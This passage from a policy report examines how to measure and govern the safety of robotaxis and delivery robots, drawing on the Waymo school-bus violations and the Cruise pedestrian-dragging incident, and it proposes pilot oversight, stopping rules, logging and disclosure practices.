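For other operators, even a basic comparison is impossible. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims because the data are inconsistent. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that the federal data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

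### Why a low crash rate doesn't show fair treatment

A crash rate doesn't count people who had to act to avoid a crash, as Josh Robertson's family did in Chicago when they got out of a robot's way. The rate may even fall if robots become such a nuisance that wheelchair users stop going out.

Miles are also the wrong denominator for measuring how a vehicle treats cyclists. Crashes per mile depend partly on how many cyclists the vehicle meets, so a robotaxi could have few crashes with cyclists because it drives where few people cycle. A researcher needs to know how many times it met a cyclist and what happened each time. The delivery company's measures of risk to each group therefore use encounters instead of miles.

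An average can also hide poor results in particular places. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it proves very little.

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of people affected by traffic crashes, has proposed a "Gain & Guard Rule" that automated vehicles would have to meet before full commercial deployment (*SAFETY FIRST, ALWAYS*). The "gain" is at least a tenfold reduction in the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes compared with human driving, averaged over all the operational design domains where a vehicle is approved to drive and weighted by how much it drives in each. The "guard" requires that these rates be no higher than those of human drivers in any single domain.

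Suppose a robotaxi does 95% of its driving in dry weather, where it crashes 4% as often as human drivers, and 5% in rain, where it crashes 20% more often than they do. If human drivers have the same crash rate in both conditions, the robotaxi's overall crash rate is just under a tenth of theirs. It achieves the gain but fails the guard because it does worse than people in rain, so its operator would have to improve it or stop running it in the rain. Marco Conner, the organisation's policy counsel, argues in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that strong results in some conditions must not make up for unacceptable ones in others.

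The tenfold requirement is demanding. Waymo's own figures show about a twentyfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries but less than a sixfold reduction in injury crashes overall. A regulator that applied the rule strictly would hold back a vehicle five times safer than human drivers, and people would be hurt in crashes it could have prevented. The floor is easier to defend because it stops a company from improving its average at the expense of people in one place.

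However, the guard applies to conditions and places, not groups of people, so it has the same gap as the EU's test of overall risk. Britain's draft principle on disproportionate risk would cover that gap. The organisation's framework also goes somewhat beyond crashes by proposing that regulators step in when vehicles persistently break traffic law, for example by blocking crosswalks, even if nobody is hurt.

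The delivery company could require that enforcement leave no group worse off than the nominal planner did. But dividing the encounters by group leaves few in each. If Rule 1 covers mobility scooters and they make up 15% of the 540 encounters with enforcement on, the company has only 81 to judge by. Four failures would be a rate of about 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 12%. Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a company compared 20 groups that enforcement had not affected, using the usual 5% threshold for each, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference.

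The company should choose a few groups in advance and state how large an increase in failures it would tolerate for each. If there are too few encounters on the street to rule out such an increase for a group, the company should not report that the group is safe. It can instead stage equal numbers of encounters with each group and use the street results to check that the staged encounters are realistic.

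## Running the pilot and handling incidents

The delivery company has planned a 180-day trial of 20 robots, with enforcement switched on or off at random. It still has to decide who is in charge each day, what to tell people on the pavement, and what to do when a robot breaks a rule or hurts someone.

### Who is in charge

Anyone working on the pilot, including attendants and remote operators, should be able to stop any robot without giving a reason. An outside reviewer should be able to stop the whole pilot. After an incident, only the pilot's manager should be able to restart what was stopped, and only with the reviewer's written agreement. Someone other than the manager should control the rules, so that a manager who is behind on deliveries can't relax them.

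The number of operators needed depends on the number of alerts. The robots may raise about 60 false alarms a day under Rule 2. If each takes 2 minutes and the robots run for 10 hours, a single operator is busy a fifth of the time, so about one alert in five arrives while she is handling another. With two operators, fewer than one alert in 50 would arrive while both are busy. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars, but they only answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously.

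### What remote operators may override

In 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven American companies what their remote staff may do, and published the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Motional's staff can approve or suggest a path but can't steer. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

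An incident in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on that claim. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

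The agent was in Michigan, so probably didn't lack an American driving licence, as the senator's staff wondered. The staff also asked about a slow connection, but the stop arms were out before and after the answer, so a delay probably doesn't explain the error either. A more general problem is that a vehicle can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect an obstacle, but it has less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it asked because it couldn't tell from its own sensors.

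The delivery company's operators also supply facts. An operator who releases a robot under Rule 2 is in effect reporting that the person on the ground doesn't need help. While attendants are present, one should walk over and check before the robot leaves. Once they are gone, a second operator should confirm the report, and if either operator can't tell, they should assume the person needs help. Operators may always stop a robot, but they may not send it closer to a person than the rules allow. Since the crash in Chicago, they also may not send one through a bus shelter.

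### Passers-by who cannot consent

Robotaxi tests involve pedestrians who, unlike passengers, can't agree to take part. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi et al., 2024) argues that road testing therefore raises the same issues as research on human subjects. It applies the principles of the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics: respect for persons, which normally requires informed consent; beneficence, which requires researchers to limit harm; and justice, which requires a fair distribution of burdens and benefits. US federal research rules don't bind most vehicle tests, because the government doesn't fund them.

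In emergency medicine, a review board can approve a study on unconscious patients without their consent if the researchers consult the community and later publish their findings. Goedicke and colleagues think approval by a public authority can take the place of consent in much the same way for vehicle tests, as long as the authority receives enough data to make an informed decision.

The comparison is limited because the American emergency rules require a prospect of direct benefit to the patient, whereas a wheelchair user may gain nothing from the robots. She is also conscious, so the company could ask her opinion. It can't ask everyone, but it can consult organisations of disabled people and respond to individual objections, for example by keeping robots away from one resident's ramp when she leaves for work.

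The company should submit its plan to a research-ethics committee, possibly a university partner's, even if the law doesn't require it. The members who review the trial should include a disabled pedestrian. They should examine the days with enforcement off, the recordings of disabled people and the staged collapses. Volunteers in staged encounters can give individual consent, so the company must ask them for it.

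Signs on the robots and along the routes should give the operating hours and a phone number that a person answers. Blind residents need the same information in a recorded message. The notice should explain that the robots behave differently on different days, but not which days, because people might change their behaviour if they knew. Notice is not consent, since someone who dislikes what it says still has to use the street.

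### Stopping rules fixed in advance

The company should write down what will stop the trial before anyone has a result to defend. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Event | What stops | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A robot injures someone | All robots | The reviewer has seen the video and accepts the explanation |
| A robot leaves a wheelchair user stuck in the road | All robots on that route | The company has found the cause and repeated the track test |
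| An alert goes unanswered for a minute | Deliveries, until operators catch up | Enough operators are on duty |
| 10 or more encounters in a block of 50 fail, with enforcement either on or off | The comparison | The reviewer agrees that continuing is justified |

The last threshold rarely stops a trial that is going as expected. With a true failure rate of 10%, the rate assumed for the nominal planner, only 2.5% of blocks would reach it. If the rate were 20%, 56% of blocks would. But each setting gets about 3 encounters a day, so a block takes about 17 days, and people could suffer for weeks before the count revealed a problem. The company therefore also needs the rules about single events. The outside reviewer should track the results for each setting, and the staff who run the robots shouldn't see them until the end.

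### One log entry

The event log that the law requires for road vehicles would leave out most ethical interventions, so the pilot needs a fuller one. An entry for a single encounter might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time, place and versions | 14 May, 10:42:17.3, High Street; software 3.2, rules 5, enforcement on |
| What the robot perceived | Wheelchair user (probability 0.83), 9.6 metres ahead, approaching at 1.1 metres a second; pavement 1.7 metres wide; no kerb ramp |
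| Which rule applied | Rule 1, default response |
| What the nominal planner proposed | Continue near the middle of the pavement at 1.2 metres a second, leaving her 0.6 metres |
| What the robot did instead | Pulled in to the kerb side and stopped after 3.6 seconds, leaving her 1.1 metres |
| Who else acted | Attendant pressed the encounter button; no remote operator |
| What happened | She passed at 10:42:24 without stopping, and told the attendant that the robot's turn had startled her |

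Without the planner's proposal, nobody could tell whether enforcement had changed anything, since the robot might have pulled in anyway. The outcome has to come from the attendant or the video. If a remote operator takes part, the entry also needs the question she received, the picture on her screen and her answer. May Mobility, one of the companies that replied to Senator Markey's office, records its remote staff's screens but doesn't keep the raw data behind them after a session. The delivery company could delete routine video once the judges have finished with it, and keep incident video until the review and any legal claim are over.

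### School buses and a rule that failed in service

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule. It is a traffic law, but it protects children and is much clearer than most ethical rules.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that led the regulator to investigate. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued along the other side.

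Waymo gave the cause of such failures in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars also had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. The requirements to stop for school buses and to avoid holding them up had not conflicted before this update.

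Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, reporting 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Violations continued after the fix. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 23 violations in total by late January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that at least four came after the update. The January violation that followed a remote agent's wrong answer shows that correcting one cause can leave others.

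On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, and it will examine whether the fix was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation.

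Austin's school district had asked Waymo much earlier to pause from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Four days after the request, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply. Waymo declined. It believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's safety chief later pointed to more than 10,000 violations a year by Austin's human drivers.

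We can't use that total to compare the two groups without knowing how many times each met a stopped bus. A competent and careful driver would also obey the law regardless of what average drivers do. A pause would have inconvenienced passengers, and some would have travelled in human-driven cars instead. But Waymo and the district had not agreed on a threshold for a pause, so they argued about it while children were still using the buses.

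California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because several had entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country in November 2026 while it worked on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

### Cruise and a fallback that caused harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over (Fortune, 2024), which is normally a sensible way to clear the road after a crash. But the woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), causing severe injuries.

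The delivery company's rules could cause a similar accident. If a robot knocked a man down beside a kerb ramp just as a wheelchair user approached, the addition to Rule 2 would require the robot to move off the ramp, even if the man's leg were caught under the robot. The company needs a rule, ranked above the others, that the robot stays still after possible contact with a person until somebody has looked underneath. If this leaves a ramp blocked, the attendant can lift the robot away once it is safe.

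Cruise then failed to tell the authorities plainly what had happened. Its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging in meetings with officials. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and the staff didn't mention it aloud, according to a law firm's review quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Cruise says California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because of this omission. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

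The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish intent to mislead. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

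After an injury, the delivery company should send the authorities a written account within a day. The account should begin with the worst known fact and include the complete video. Prompt reporting is feasible, as when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 and the company told the regulator the same day, then filed its formal report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

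After an incident, the company should preserve the logs before anyone restarts the robot, and give them to an investigator whose pay doesn't depend on the findings. The investigator should determine whether the cause was perception, the rules, the robot's movement or a person's decision, then search the earlier logs for the same fault. The investigator should do the same search after a near miss, because it may reveal a fault before anyone is injured.

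### Changing a rule

The company may find during the trial that one of its rules is wrong. It can control a change as follows:

1. Anyone, including a passer-by, can propose a change. The proposal identifies the encounters that show the problem and says who would be better or worse off.
2. The person in charge of the rules drafts the new wording and consults the people it affects.
3. Engineers check the whole rule set for conflicts, then replay every logged encounter under the old and new wording. They examine each one in which the robot would act differently.
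4. If the robots will move differently, the company repeats the hardware and track tests for that manoeuvre and runs the new version in shadow mode for a week.
5. The manager and the outside reviewer approve the change. The authority that issued the permit receives both versions beforehand, and must agree if the change alters who bears a risk or breaks a permit condition.

Changes to perception, prediction or maps should go through the same tests, because Waymo's school-bus fault began with a prediction update. In an emergency, the company should first restrict the robots, for instance by keeping them off one street, and tell the authority the same day. It can then test a permanent fix without rushing.

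A rule change also affects which data still count. If the company changes Rule 1 on day 90, it will have about 270 encounters with enforcement on and 270 with it off. The "on" encounters happened under the old rule, so they can't count towards the new rule's failure rate. The "off" encounters still show how the nominal planner behaves, but the company didn't randomise those days against the new rule, and people may have grown used to the robots since. The new version therefore needs its own 180 days of testing. If the company changes only Rule 2, it can still use the Rule 1 results as long as the replays show no difference in those encounters.

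The company also has to check on the street that a fix worked. If a fault appeared in one encounter in 100, the company needs about 300 encounters without that fault, by the rule of three. Collecting them would take about 100 days with enforcement on half the time.

### Liability for an intervention

An enforcement layer may cause an injury that the nominal planner would not have caused. For example, it might brake the bus company's minibus for a cyclist who isn't there and make a standing passenger fall.

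The United States has no federal liability statute for automated vehicles, as National Law Review explains, so injured people rely on state law. They may argue that the driving system is a defective product, and could bring claims against the vehicle's maker, the system's supplier and the remote operator. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to a company when its automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. Regulators consider these notices in permit decisions, so if the ethics layer makes a vehicle cross a solid line to protect a cyclist, the violation could count against the company's permit.

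The passenger's best evidence might be the log, which shows that the nominal planner proposed to drive on. Her lawyer could argue that the bus company had a safer option in the same computer and overruled it. The company could reply that a court should judge the design over all its encounters, and that enforcement prevents more injuries than it causes, but it would need results from real streets to support this. When enforcement is off, an injured person could make the opposite claim, because the log may show that the layer would have prevented the injury.

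Both claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, which a log can't fully establish. The planner's proposal covers only the next few seconds, and other people might have reacted differently to it. Companies also use such comparisons to defend themselves. Blad reported that after the Santa Monica collision, Waymo said its model showed that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, while its car had slowed to under 6 mph. An independent expert should be able to rerun any model that a company relies on this way.

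A company needs records of the planner's proposals to show that enforcement helps. Rather than stop recording them, it should agree with its suppliers in advance on who pays, and buy insurance that explicitly covers interventions. It should also compensate injured passers-by without making them prove fault, because they never agreed to join the trial.

### Confidentiality and publication

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo argued that the figures would reveal its engineering progress and staffing plans to competitors. It added that the number of requests means little, because its cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. The senator's report says the public needs the figures to judge how autonomous the vehicles are.

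Waymo has a point about raw requests, but a company could instead publish how many answers changed what a vehicle did. Motional disclosed something similar without revealing its software. It told Senator Markey's office in a letter that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%.

Records of operator help can change how a pilot's results are interpreted. If robots handle 513 of 540 encounters correctly, but an operator told them what to do in 100 of those 513, enforcement succeeded without an operator's help in only 413. The company should publish both totals.

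Goedicke and colleagues propose that companies share test data through a trusted body, partly to compensate the public for the risk. They point out that American medical-device makers already report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to a public database that competitors can learn from. A trusted body would suit the delivery company's video, which is too revealing to post online because it shows where disabled people go. A university could hold the video and give approved researchers access.

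The rest can be public. Before the trial, the company should publish its plan and stopping rules. Afterwards, it should publish the encounter counts, every version of the rules and a summary of each incident. It should set the publication date in advance, and its contract with the outside reviewer should let the reviewer publish the results if the company doesn't.
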